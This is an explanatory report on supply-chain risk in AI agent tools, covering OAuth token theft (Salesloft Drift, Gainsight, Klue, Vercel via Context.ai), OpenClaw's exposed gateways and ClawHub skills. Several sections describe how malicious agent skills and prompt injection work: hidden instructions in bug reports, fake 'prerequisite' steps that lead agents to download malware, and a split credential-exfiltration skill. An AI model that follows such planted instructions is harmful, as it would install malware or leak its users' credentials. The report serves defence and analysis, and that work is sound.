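# Supply-chain risk in AI agent tools: OAuth permissions, exposed instances and agent skills

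## How agent tools get access, add-ons and a network address

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending email. It needs access to its user's accounts, a machine to run on and, often, add-ons that let it do particular tasks. Other people supply much of this. A company may run the agent and keep the credentials for all its customers' accounts on its own servers, while strangers write the add-ons and a public website distributes them. Supply-chain risk in agent tools is the risk that an attacker who compromises one such supplier, server or file reaches the systems of everyone who relies on it. Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 happened this way. It helps to compare them by what people trusted, who granted that trust, what it gave access to, and which control would have stopped or limited the harm.

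### The software supply chain

Software supply-chain risk is older than AI agents. A program's supply chain is everything it depends on that other people made, and the route by which it arrives. For example, a developer whose Python program has to read spreadsheets can type one install command instead of writing that code. A tool then downloads a package containing the code from PyPI, a public registry of Python packages, along with any other packages it depends on. By installing one package, the developer may end up running code written by a dozen strangers, all of it with the same rights on the machine as the developer's own code.

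Attackers publish packages as well. One of them, pyconau-funtimes, appears in *MalSkillBench*, a test collection of malicious agent add-ons (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Installing it was enough to run a script that opened a connection to the attacker's server and gave the attacker a command line on the victim's computer.

Developers have some standard defences. Pinning fixes an installed component to one exact, reviewed version, so that a later poisoned release is not installed automatically. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs, which limits the damage if malicious code gets in anyway.

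### OAuth grants: access without a password

Much of the data an agent works on is in its user's accounts at other companies, such as a mailbox, calendar or customer database. Agents commonly get access to these accounts through OAuth. An OAuth grant is a user's permission for one application to act on their account at another service without having the password. In *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the text of the current standard, Hardt (2012) listed the problems with the older practice of giving applications the password. Each application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and had access to the whole account with no time limit. The user could remove one application's access only by changing the password, which also cut off all the others. A break-in at any one application exposed the password and all the data it protected.

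OAuth replaces the password with a separate credential for each application. Suppose a user wants an agent product to manage their Google Calendar. The product's developers have already registered it with Google and received an identifier and a secret, by which Google recognises the application. From there the procedure, as Google documents it for web applications, runs roughly like this:

1. The user clicks a button to connect the calendar. The product sends the user's browser to a page at Google, and the link carries a list of scopes. A scope is the part of an OAuth grant that defines which data and actions it covers.
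2. Google logs the user in on its own page, with a second factor (such as a code from a phone) if the account has one. The product never sees the password.
3. Google shows a consent screen with the application's name and the permissions it requests. The user accepts or refuses.
4. If the user accepts, Google sends the browser back with a code, and the product's server exchanges the code for an access token and a refresh token. The access token is the credential that the product presents to use the grant. The refresh token lasts longer, and its only use is to obtain new access tokens.
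5. The product sends the access token along with each request to the calendar. When that token expires, the product sends the refresh token to Google and receives a new access token. The user does not have to be present.

A token's scopes limit what it can do, so an access token for Google Calendar does not open Google Contacts. Within those scopes, the token works without the password or the second factor, because the user already proved their identity to Google with both in step 2. When a request reaches the calendar, Google checks that the token is valid and covers the action. In the plain form of OAuth, it does not check who is sending the request, so a thief can use a copied access token until it expires. Hardt allows services to require a further credential alongside the token, and a web application normally has to present its own secret when it uses a refresh token. That secret adds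 less protection than it appears to, since an attacker who has broken into the application's servers will probably find it there along with the refresh token.

Those servers usually store the refresh tokens, often in one database for all customers. Google's *OAuth 2.0 Policies* require developers to encrypt stored tokens, and to revoke and then delete them once the application no longer needs them. Users can also revoke an application's access themselves. Google invalidates a refresh token after six months without use and, if the token covers Gmail, when the user changes their password. A password change does not normally invalidate tokens without Gmail access, so someone who suspects a break-in and only changes their password may leave the attacker with access.

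Agent products make this system harder to use carefully. Google advises developers to request each scope only when the application needs it. For example, an app that can save events should not request calendar access until the user presses "Add to Calendar". That works for an application with a fixed set of buttons, but an agent takes free-text requests, and the next one could be to find an invoice, move a meeting or share a file. Developers cannot predict which, so it is tempting to request read and write access to the whole account during setup. They could instead show a new consent screen whenever a task requires one, but agents also act while the user is asleep or in a meeting and not there to approve the request.

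Agents also need long-lived tokens because they work while the user is away. Google Cloud administrators can require users in their organisation to log in again every 1 to 24 hours. The rule also applies to third-party applications whose grants cover Google Cloud, and their requests fail when the session ends until the user logs in again. This protects well against stolen tokens, but it would also interrupt an agent working overnight. Broad scopes and long-lived refresh tokens therefore make sense for the product, although both conflict with the principle of least privilege. Users have to decide whether to grant access from a consent screen that lists the permissions but doesn't show how well the vendor protects its database.

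### Agent skills

An OAuth grant gives an agent access to an account, and add-ons determine much of what the agent then does. The add-on discussed most in this report is the agent skill, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made it an open standard that December. OpenAI and several makers of agent software have since adopted it.

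Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in a skill's folder, SKILL.md, which the agent reads as instructions. The file opens with a short header that gives the skill's name (at most 64 characters) and describes what it does and when to use it (at most 1,024). The header can also state the author and version, but neither is required. Below the header, the author can write anything in any form. The folder may also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents, and templates or data.

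Agents load a skill in stages because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the agent starts, it reads only the names and descriptions of the installed skills, which go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. When a request matches a description, the agent reads that skill's whole SKILL.md file, and it opens the skill's other files only if the task needs them. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks for the text of a PDF to be extracted and summarised. The agent reads the PDF skill's SKILL.md but skips a separate guide to filling in forms. If the task had involved a form, the agent would have read that guide too and could have run a script supplied with the skill.

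When the agent runs such a script, the model receives only the output, not the code. This leaves the model less text to process, but it also means the model may well run a script without having read it.

A skill has no permission screen like the ones phone apps show before using the photos or microphone, because it is not a separate program with its own account. According to *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect malicious skills, a skill's text influences what the model decides, and the model acts through the tools the agent already has, which can include reading files, running commands and making network requests. The operating system treats all of these actions as the agent's, with the permissions of the user who started it. The skill format has an experimental "allowed-tools" field that lists pre-approved tools the skill may use, but the skill's own author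 fills in the list, and not every agent supports the field.

What a skill can access depends on where the agent runs. In October 2025, Anthropic ran skills on its API in a closed environment without network access, which prevents much theft. In Claude Code, its agent for programmers, the same skill would run on the programmer's own machine. Anthropic advised users to stick to skills they had written themselves or obtained from Anthropic. If they used any others, it advised them to treat those skills like any software they install and to inspect every file.

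Skills are one of several kinds of add-on for agents, and the terms overlap in practice. A skill gives an agent instructions for carrying out a task. According to Anthropic's *Skills overview*, a plugin can bundle skills with connections to outside services and ready-made commands, so installing one may add several skills. An MCP server is a program that offers agents tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a shared interface for connecting agents to other systems. An ordinary package is code for other code to call, and it works without a model reading it.

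### OpenClaw, its gateway and ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that users run on a laptop or rented server and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, a pun on Claude. Anthropic's lawyers objected, and it became Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw three days later, when the project reported more than 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Reports from that winter use all of the last three names. OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, connects the agent to the chat apps, controls who may give it orders and which tools it may use, and can run commands on the machine. Users can install skills from ClawHub, the project's public registry. Most users find their skills there, according to VirusTotal (2026), a Google-owned malware-scanning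 service that ClawHub now uses. Wang and colleagues put the registry at over 30,000 skills in March 2026, and Guo and colleagues (2026) put it at over 64,000.

The agent can run any command, read and write files, and send messages through any account its user connects. By default, it runs commands on the host machine without requiring approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this as a deliberate convenience for a single trusted operator. Users can confine the agent to a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the machine.

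Installing a skill from ClawHub copies its folder into the agent's workspace. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, a workspace skill overrides any other skill with the same name, so a downloaded skill can replace one that came with the program. The agent may use any eligible skill it finds unless the user lists the permitted ones. If a user stores a password-like key for a particular skill, OpenClaw makes it available to the agent's process on the host, outside any sandbox, while the agent works. OpenClaw's maintainers tell users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them.

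The gateway also listens for connections at a network address. On an ordinary installation this is the loopback address, which only programs on the same computer can reach. Someone who wants to use the agent from elsewhere may change the setting. The project's container images, which package the program with everything it needs to run, accept connections more widely by default, and OpenClaw's *Security* guidance recommends combining them with a login. An exposed instance is a running copy of an agent program that answers connections from the public internet, whether or not it has a login. A login makes a large difference, but on an exposed instance it is the main barrier. OpenClaw treats anyone who gets past it as a trusted operator, and anyone who can send messages to an agent shares its power to use tools.

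### Prompt injection

An attacker who cannot log in to an agent may still be able to influence it through prompt injection, which is placing text in an email, web page or document that the agent will read so that it follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. This works because a language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and outside material together as text, and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest.

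Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, report a test that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on a commercial assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes repairs. Anyone allowed to file a report could put instructions in it, and the testers found that they could hide these from a person viewing the page while the assistant still read them in the underlying text. The assistant's developers had argued that a user who sends it a report consents to whatever it then does. Eykholt and colleagues concluded that this consent is not a reliable safeguard, which seems right because the user cannot see the hidden instructions.

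When OpenClaw took its present name in January 2026, the project described prompt injection as unsolved across the industry. It accepts a report of prompt injection as a vulnerability only if the attack also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. It advises users to assume that outsiders can manipulate the model and to restrict what a manipulated model could reach. This advice follows the principle of least privilege, but restricting an agent's access also makes it less useful.

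### Harm without malicious code

Users install a skill so that the agent will follow the instructions in its SKILL.md file. An attacker can therefore put instructions directly in that file instead of hiding them in other material.

Part of the danger is familiar from packages. Guo and colleagues found a skill called math-calculator with a script that did exactly what pyconau-funtimes had done, down to the structure of the code, with a different server at the other end. A scanner that looks for bad code has something to find there. Another skill, google-workspace, needed no such script. Under the heading "Prerequisites", its text told the agent to download a program from elsewhere and run it. An agent that takes this for an ordinary setup step installs the malware itself, although the skill's folder contains none. An agent without the power to run commands can do harm too, as 1Password's *From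 magic to malware* points out: it can present the malicious step to its user as the standard way to install the skill, and the user then carries it out. (1Password sells a password manager and other security products.)

A skill can do harm without containing malware. Its text can direct an agent to drop its safety rules, pursue a different goal from the one its user set, or work false statements into its answers. Text can also be one part of a theft. Wang and colleagues describe a skill for diagnosing connection problems whose instructions direct the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files. A settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle and specifies where to send it, and a script sends it. Because support tools routinely collect and upload files, the theft is apparent only when someone reads the three parts together, and a scanner that checks them one by one can miss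 it.

Instructions are less dependable for an attacker than code, since the model may not comply. Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills, had a real coding agent load each one in a sandbox, and kept those whose harmful behaviour occurred. The pass rate was 94.5% for attacks through code and 75.8% for attacks through text. The text was also harder to catch. The best specialised scanner they tested found 98.4% of the code attacks but did far worse on the rest. In public registries, though, they classed hardly any skills as prompt injection. Of the 703 malicious skills they collected there and on sharing sites, 86.3% named a fake prerequisite, much as google-workspace did, using a few lines of plain English to persuade the agent to fetch the malware. They counted these separately, as impersonation of a trusted component, even though they had used google-workspace itself to illustrate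 prompt injection.

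## Salesloft Drift, 2025: tokens stolen from one chat agent

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and find sales leads. Many companies connect it to Salesforce, the online service where they keep customer records. An administrator or another employee with sufficient rights has to approve the connection. In August 2025, thieves used the OAuth tokens behind these connections to copy data from companies' Salesforce accounts, without needing a malicious skill or prompt injection.

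Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the exports from August 8 to at least August 18. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft first said that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, but an August 28 update to the advisory reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email, which connects the agent to mailboxes. They had used these tokens on August 9 to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift, for any service, as compromised.

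It isn't clear how many companies lost data. Austin Larsen of Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". The 700 probably include some that lost nothing, such as the identity company Okta, which the thieves tried and failed to enter. The thieves claimed to have stolen 1.5 billion records, according to *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (2025), but they had an incentive to exaggerate.

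### How the thieves reached the tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, and posted the findings on its *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, the intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. They downloaded source code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They also explored the Salesloft and Drift systems, though Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance on the Salesloft side. They then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

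The published findings do not explain how the intruders got into GitHub, or how they moved from there to AWS. ShinyHunters, the group that claimed the theft, told the news site BleepingComputer that it had run TruffleHog, a tool that searches for passwords and keys, on the source code and found OAuth tokens for Drift and Drift Email. Salesloft said the intruders took customers' tokens from AWS. Both accounts could be true if the code contained a credential that gave access to Drift's token store. Tyler McLellan, who also co-wrote Google's advisory, gave CyberScoop a similar explanation, saying that the thieves could use a single token stolen from Salesloft to get the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

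Drift mattered because it held many customers' tokens in one place. Without it, the thieves would have had to break into hundreds of companies separately, some of them security companies with strong defences. When CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, nearly 40 companies had publicly reported being caught up in the campaign, and more than 20 of them were security vendors. The AI did not misbehave, and no published account describes anyone manipulating the chat agent. The stolen tokens would have worked just as well if they had come from an appointment-booking form.

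Customers had little chance of seeing this risk. Zscaler, a security company that lost data, had sent Salesloft a security questionnaire, and Salesloft had passed. Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that he still did not know how Salesloft stored the tokens.

### Support tickets as a source of further access

The most detailed account from an affected company is the post-mortem by Cloudflare (2025), which sells network and security services. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, and Salesforce to handle customer support. The thieves first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12 and listed the kinds of records it held. Over the next two days they counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how the support team handled cases, and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow. They then stayed away for nearly 48 hours.

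They returned on August 16 and counted the support cases. The next day they logged in from a different server and exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes. They deleted the export job 24 seconds later, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Cloudflare first learned of the problem on August 23, six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it.

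The stolen text contained customers' contact details and their correspondence with the support team, but no attachments. Cloudflare does not ask customers to put passwords or keys in support cases, but some do, for example by pasting in a log while troubleshooting. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 API tokens, credentials that let a program use a customer's Cloudflare account.

Larsen and colleagues believe the campaign's main purpose was to steal such credentials. After exporting the data, the thieves searched it for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage and analysis service. Each one could give access to another system, possibly at a company that had never used Drift. A Cloudflare customer, for instance, might have trusted only Cloudflare and had no reason to follow news about a chat agent.

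Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these credentials. Cloudflare replaced the 104 tokens as it found them, between August 26 and 29, so any that still worked when the thieves took them remained usable for at least nine days. Cloudflare found no suspicious activity connected with them. Google told CyberScoop in late August that Mandiant had not seen further use of the stolen credentials in its investigations either, but that was only days after the theft, too early to rule out later use.

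### Which controls would have helped

Limiting where a token can be used from is the defense with the best evidence. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the thieves tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept requests only from approved IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. Okta sells identity products, so it has an interest in telling this story, but Curry, whose company was a victim, drew the same lesson.

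Other customers could also have accepted connections only from Drift's own addresses. Drift had published those addresses before the attack, and Salesforce supports the restriction, as Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) points out. Salesloft later told the companies whose products connect to Drift that Drift's traffic should come only from those addresses. The thieves connected from rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.

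To set up the restriction, a company has to get the right addresses from every supplier and test that nothing breaks, which Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop can take days or weeks. Many online services do not offer it. The restriction would also fail against an intruder who could send requests from the supplier's own servers, since those have approved addresses.

Bradbury would prefer to tie each token to the application that requested it. An extension to OAuth called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) does this by requiring the application to prove that it holds a cryptographic key whenever it uses the token, so a copied token is useless by itself. Okta sells products that support DPoP. DPoP helps little if the supplier stores the key where an intruder can copy it along with the tokens, and the same is true of an application's ordinary OAuth secret.

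Narrower scopes would have reduced the loss, although they cannot protect data that an application needs. Published accounts do not list the exact permissions that companies gave Drift, but at Cloudflare they were enough to export the text of the support cases. A chat agent that puts visitors in touch with a company may need to look up a contact or open a new case, but it probably does not need every old case. Cloudflare now advises companies to apply least privilege to outside applications and not to let suppliers use administrator accounts. In the email thefts, a narrower grant limited the damage. A Drift Email token opened only the mailbox that someone had connected, not other accounts at the same company. Elastic, a software company, found that the breach had exposed a single email account.

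Shorter token lifetimes offer limited protection. An access token that expired after an hour would still have allowed a three-minute export, and a thief who also had a working refresh token could have obtained another. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week. This would limit the use of an old stolen token, but an intruder still inside the supplier's systems can take the new one. That was a real possibility in the Drift case, since Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs from March 22 to September 5.

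Revoking unneeded tokens is a simpler improvement. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, but left its token active and planned to retire it at the end of August. The thieves used it before then. SpyCloud, another security company, lost data even though it was no longer a Salesloft customer, according to the security software vendor Trend Micro.

Removing secrets from support tickets would have made the second step much less useful to the thieves, although it would not have stopped them from entering Salesforce or copying names and email addresses. A company can also do this without help from Salesloft or Salesforce. Within days, Cloudflare wrote tools to find its own tokens in the stolen text, and it could presumably have run similar tools on new tickets as they arrived. Such tools work best on credentials with a recognisable format and are likely to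 miss some passwords that customers mention in ordinary sentences.

Together these measures would have helped a lot, but most required hundreds of customers to act separately. Salesloft could have protected every customer at once by guarding the token store better. It later replaced the secrets found in its code, added tools to keep new secrets out, and stopped using GitHub personal access tokens, which the intruders had used to search for secrets.

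### Gainsight and Klue

Two later thefts followed the same pattern. Gainsight sells customer-retention software that also connects to Salesforce. According to Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, someone tested about 250 of its customers' OAuth tokens on October 22, 2025, and between November 16 and 19 used the ones that worked. Salesforce noticed that the requests weren't coming from Gainsight's IP addresses and revoked all the tokens. Google said more than 200 Salesforce accounts were possibly affected, according to TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies*.

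Token lifetime mattered much more in the Gainsight case than in the Drift case. On November 20, people who said they were the attackers sent Mandiant a file of 285 tokens. The newest dated from August 2023 and the oldest from October 2017, so some customers' data had been protected for years by a credential that never expired. Gainsight called this the systemic cause. Its tokens now change every few hours, and each refresh token works only once, so an old copy stops working once the real application has used the token.

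Nobody has established where the tokens came from. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* cited a BleepingComputer report that the theft was a continuation of the Drift breach. Gainsight thinks the thieves obtained the tokens around August 2023, long before anyone broke into Salesloft, because the whole set existed in its systems only during that period. This is good evidence of when someone copied the tokens, but weaker evidence of when the thieves got the copy, since an old file can be stolen years later. Mandiant found no sign of an active intruder in Gainsight's logs, but the logs went back only one year.

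The theft at Klue in June 2026 was closer to the Drift case. Klue collects information about its customers' competitors and connects to the customers' sales systems. Huntress, one of the affected companies, said the intruders entered on June 11 with a credential that Klue had created for a prototype and then abandoned (summarised in Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*, 2026). They stole customers' tokens for Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and several other services, then tried to extort the customers, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, the US brokerage regulator. At least three other technology companies, Recorded Future, Jamf and Tanium, confirmed that the thieves had reached their Salesforce accounts.

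Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) treats all three thefts as one series. It reports that the thieves' activity often looked the same as the connected application's normal traffic, and that tools looking for suspicious logins frequently missed it. Microsoft sells a product for monitoring such connections, but its finding fits what happened at Cloudflare, which learned of the theft only when its suppliers told it. In the Drift and Gainsight cases, however, the requests came from addresses that the real application did not use, so companies that checked for this could have distinguished them from normal traffic.

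## Vercel and Context.ai, 2026: one employee's "Allow All" grant

In 2026, an attacker reached Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other companies, through a small company called Context.ai. Unlike the companies that lost data through Drift, which had chosen to connect it to their customer records, Vercel was not a customer of the supplier involved. One of its employees had signed up for Context.ai's AI office tool with a work Google account. The attacker took over that account, moved from there into Vercel's internal systems, and read credentials that Vercel stored for its customers.

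The tool, Context AI Office Suite, came out in June 2025. Its users worked with AI agents to build presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could also let the agents act in their other applications, according to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026). The agents needed OAuth grants to act in those applications, so a break-in at Context.ai could give an attacker tokens for many people's accounts elsewhere, as happened at Drift.

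### From one infected computer to Vercel's customers

The start of the attack is the least certain part. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a Context.ai employee's computer was infected with Lumma, malware that steals saved passwords and other login data. The browser history showed the employee searching for and downloading cheats for the game Roblox, which are a common source of such malware. The stolen data included logins for Google Workspace, Google's email, file storage and office software for organisations, and for several services that developers use.

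Hudson Rock, which sells intelligence about this kind of malware, calls the infection the "likely" origin of the breach because its database contains no other infection at Context.ai and this one came about a month before the break-in. The infection is a good candidate, but one firm's database won't contain every infection, and the logins Hudson Rock lists include none for AWS, where the break-in happened. The employee could open the settings of Context.ai's own projects on Vercel, which may have held further keys, but that alone would not have given access to Vercel's internal systems.

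As of April 21, Context.ai had not explained how the intruder got in, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026). The cloud security company Wiz calls the malware link unconfirmed in *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026), while Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) marks it as confirmed. Wiz's description fits the published evidence better.

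According to Context.ai, it found an intruder in its AWS environment in March, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, and informed one customer. It also shut down the environment and withdrew the Office Suite. On April 19, after receiving information from Vercel, Context.ai said the intruder had probably copied some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown and appeared to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

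It isn't clear when the attacker first used that token. Trend Micro dates the first use to March and cites both companies, but neither Vercel's bulletin nor Context.ai's April 19 statement gives a date. The date matters because closing the servers did not revoke tokens that someone had already copied. If the attacker first used the token after the shutdown, Context.ai could have prevented the breach at Vercel by revoking all of the suite's grants in March, as Google's policies require once an application no longer needs them.

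Vercel's security bulletin (2026) describes the remaining steps. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and, through it, the employee's Vercel account. From there they entered an internal Vercel environment and moved through other systems until they could list and decrypt customers' environment variables.

Vercel has not explained how the attacker got from a Google account to a Vercel account. Trend Micro suggests that the two accounts may have shared a login, or that the attacker may have found credentials in email or files or got in through another connected tool. Permission to read the employee's email could have been enough if Vercel sent login links or password resets there. Vercel declined to answer questions from the news site CyberScoop, which reported in *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* that the company had not said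 which internal systems the attacker reached.

### Why the "sensitive" setting mattered

An environment variable is a named value that a program reads from the system it runs on instead of from its own code. Developers use environment variables for ordinary settings, such as a website's public address, and for secrets, such as a database password or a payment service key. Storing secrets this way keeps them out of the source code, which more people can usually read. A company that hosts its website on Vercel enters the variables there, and Vercel supplies them when it builds and runs the site.

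At the time of the breach, Vercel had two ways of storing environment variables. By default, anyone with access to the project could read a variable's value later. If a developer marked the variable as "sensitive", people could replace its value but not view it. Vercel announced this option in *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, explaining that it encrypted all variables but could decrypt sensitive ones only during builds.

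Trend Micro describes the default variables as unencrypted, but Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said that the company encrypts all of them in storage. Such encryption protects against someone who steals a disk or copies the database, but the system still decrypts the values for any account with permission to read them, which is how the attacker could read the default variables. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had read any sensitive variables.

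Each stolen value could be a credential for another system, like those in Cloudflare's support tickets. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects might keep 500 to 1,500 there. It gives no source for the estimate, and many variables are harmless settings. Vercel has said that the breach affected a limited subset of customers but has not said how many.

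Those customers had to replace their keys at the services that had issued them. Vercel warned that deleting a project or a Vercel account was not enough, because a stolen database password would still open the database. Trend Micro adds that a website already running on Vercel keeps using the old key until its owner redeploys the site. To avoid an interruption, the owner would have to create a new key, store it in Vercel, redeploy the site, and only then cancel the old key, which a thief could use until it was cancelled.

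On April 20, Vercel said it would make new variables sensitive by default. According to a release note for its command-line tool, this default covers variables for live sites and previews (test versions of a site), but not those for development. Vercel has since changed the system again, and its *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* describes how developers choose between "Config" variables, which people can read later, and "Secret" variables, which they cannot.

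The same update retired a policy that let a company force its developers to make every variable sensitive. The policy was inconvenient because it also hid harmless settings that developers might need to check, but without it, protection depends on each developer classifying each value correctly. Variables created by an outside service connected to Vercel also take more work to protect. According to Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*, customers must disconnect the service, replace its keys and reconnect it before they can store such a value as a secret.

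### What the two companies said about each other

CyberScoop observed that Vercel and Context.ai each put at least some of the blame for the breach on the other. Context.ai said that Vercel was not a customer, that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and that Vercel's internal settings appeared to have permitted this. Vercel's bulletin described Context.ai's product as a small third-party tool whose Google application was "the subject of a broader compromise", potentially affecting hundreds of users across many organisations.

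The two accounts are compatible. The employee gave Context.ai access to the account, Vercel's settings let that access extend to company data, and Context.ai failed to protect the resulting token. Vercel's customers had trusted Vercel with their keys but had no part in these decisions, and most had probably never heard of Context.ai.

The published accounts don't list the scopes behind "Allow All", so it is hard to say exactly what the employee agreed to. The Hacker News reports that Context.ai's Chrome extension asked for a separate grant to read the user's Google Drive files, and that Google removed the extension from its store on March 27. OX Security believes the breach began when the employee installed this extension. However, Vercel's bulletin identifies a different application from the one in the extension, so the extension may not have been involved.

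Vercel also had to check whether the attacker had tampered with its software. It maintains Next.js, a popular framework for building web applications, and distributes it through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. A malicious version could have reached developers who had never used Vercel's hosting. Vercel examined its packages with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and Socket, a supply-chain security company, and found no tampering. It closed the incident on October 16, 2026.

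### Claims without good evidence

On April 19, someone using the name of ShinyHunters, the group that had claimed the Drift theft, posted on a criminal forum offering Vercel's databases, access keys, employee accounts and source code for $2 million. The seller said the data could enable the largest supply-chain attack ever, according to SecurityWeek's *Next.js Creator Vercel Hacked* (2026). The post later disappeared, and ShinyHunters reportedly denied involvement. Austin Larsen, the Google analyst who co-wrote the advisory on Drift, thought the seller was probably an impostor. Vercel has confirmed the theft of some customers' credentials but not the rest of what the seller offered.

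Rauch said he strongly suspected that AI had "significantly accelerated" the attackers, because they moved quickly and knew Vercel's systems well. This is possible, but an ordinary script can also send requests quickly, and Vercel publicly documents much of its API. Trend Micro describes evidence that would support Rauch's view, such as an attacker changing approach after each error faster than a person could. Vercel has not published any such evidence.

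The stolen keys may have begun to circulate before Vercel's announcement. One Vercel customer wrote on X that OpenAI had warned them on April 10, nine days before the announcement, about a leaked key that they had stored only in Vercel. Trend Micro points out that this is a single report and does not prove that Vercel knew of the breach by then. It is also unclear how OpenAI found the key, since such warnings usually follow when a key appears in public.

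The key may have leaked in some other way. While investigating, Vercel found a small number of customer accounts that had been compromised separately, apparently not through Vercel's systems. Rauch said the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai and appeared to be spreading malware to find keys to Vercel accounts and other services, according to TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise' exposed* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Vercel's bulletin, which says the separate compromises do not appear to be a continuation or expansion of the April incident.

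Early analyses of the breach also contained serious mistakes. Trend Micro first dated the initial compromise to June 2024, which would mean the attack lasted 22 months, and suggested that customers' secrets were exposed across the whole platform. On April 21 it revised the duration to about two months and said the exposure was limited to teams whose access the attacker had directly compromised. It apologised for overstating the damage.

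### A short-lived token in OpenAI's Codex

Context.ai's tokens belonged to a product that worked in the background. A coding agent can often work with access that lasts for only one task, but a flaw in OpenAI's Codex showed that a thief may be able to use even a short-lived token. Phantom Labs, the research team at the identity and access security company BeyondTrust, reported the flaw to OpenAI in December 2025 and published its findings in March 2026.

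Codex works on code stored on GitHub. For each task, it starts a container, a closed-off environment on OpenAI's servers, and uses a short-lived GitHub OAuth token to copy the code into it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026), the setup process did not properly check the name of the branch (the version of the code the developer had chosen), so the container would run commands contained in that name. Researchers used this to extract the token.

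Ordinary setup software ran the commands, so the attacker did not have to manipulate the model's output, as in prompt injection. Someone with access to a shared project could create a malicious branch and wait for colleagues to use Codex on it. The token would then give the attacker whatever access Codex had to each colleague's code, which in some companies covers many projects.

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* (2026) describes how the researchers automated the attack so that they could steal and use the short-lived token before it expired. Both articles cover tests by researchers, and neither reports an attack on real users. OpenAI closed the hole by fixing the input checks. It also restricted access to the token inside the container and further limited the token's scope and lifetime, which would reduce the damage if someone found another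 hole.

### Approving and reviewing applications

The simplest way to prevent the Vercel breach would have been to stop the employee from connecting the tool without approval. Google Workspace administrators can block outside applications they have not reviewed, or limit them to identifying the user at login. With either setting, Context.ai would not have held a token that opened the employee's email or files. The rest of the attack depended on that token, so the theft at Context.ai would not have led to Vercel by this route.

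Requiring approval makes employees wait. New AI tools appear constantly, and someone has to decide whether each one is safe. If approval takes weeks, some employees will probably use a personal account and copy company documents into it, where administrators can see even less. A company could reduce the delay by letting people sign in to new tools freely and reviewing only those that request access to email, files or calendars. Many agent products request this access, so employees would still have to wait for them.

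Approval also depends on what the reviewer can find out. Companies had formally approved Drift, and its owner had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire. A reviewer at Vercel might also have approved Context.ai, because it would have been hard for an outsider to learn how Context.ai protected its tokens. The reviewer could more easily have noticed how broad the permissions were and asked whether a tool for making presentations needed them.

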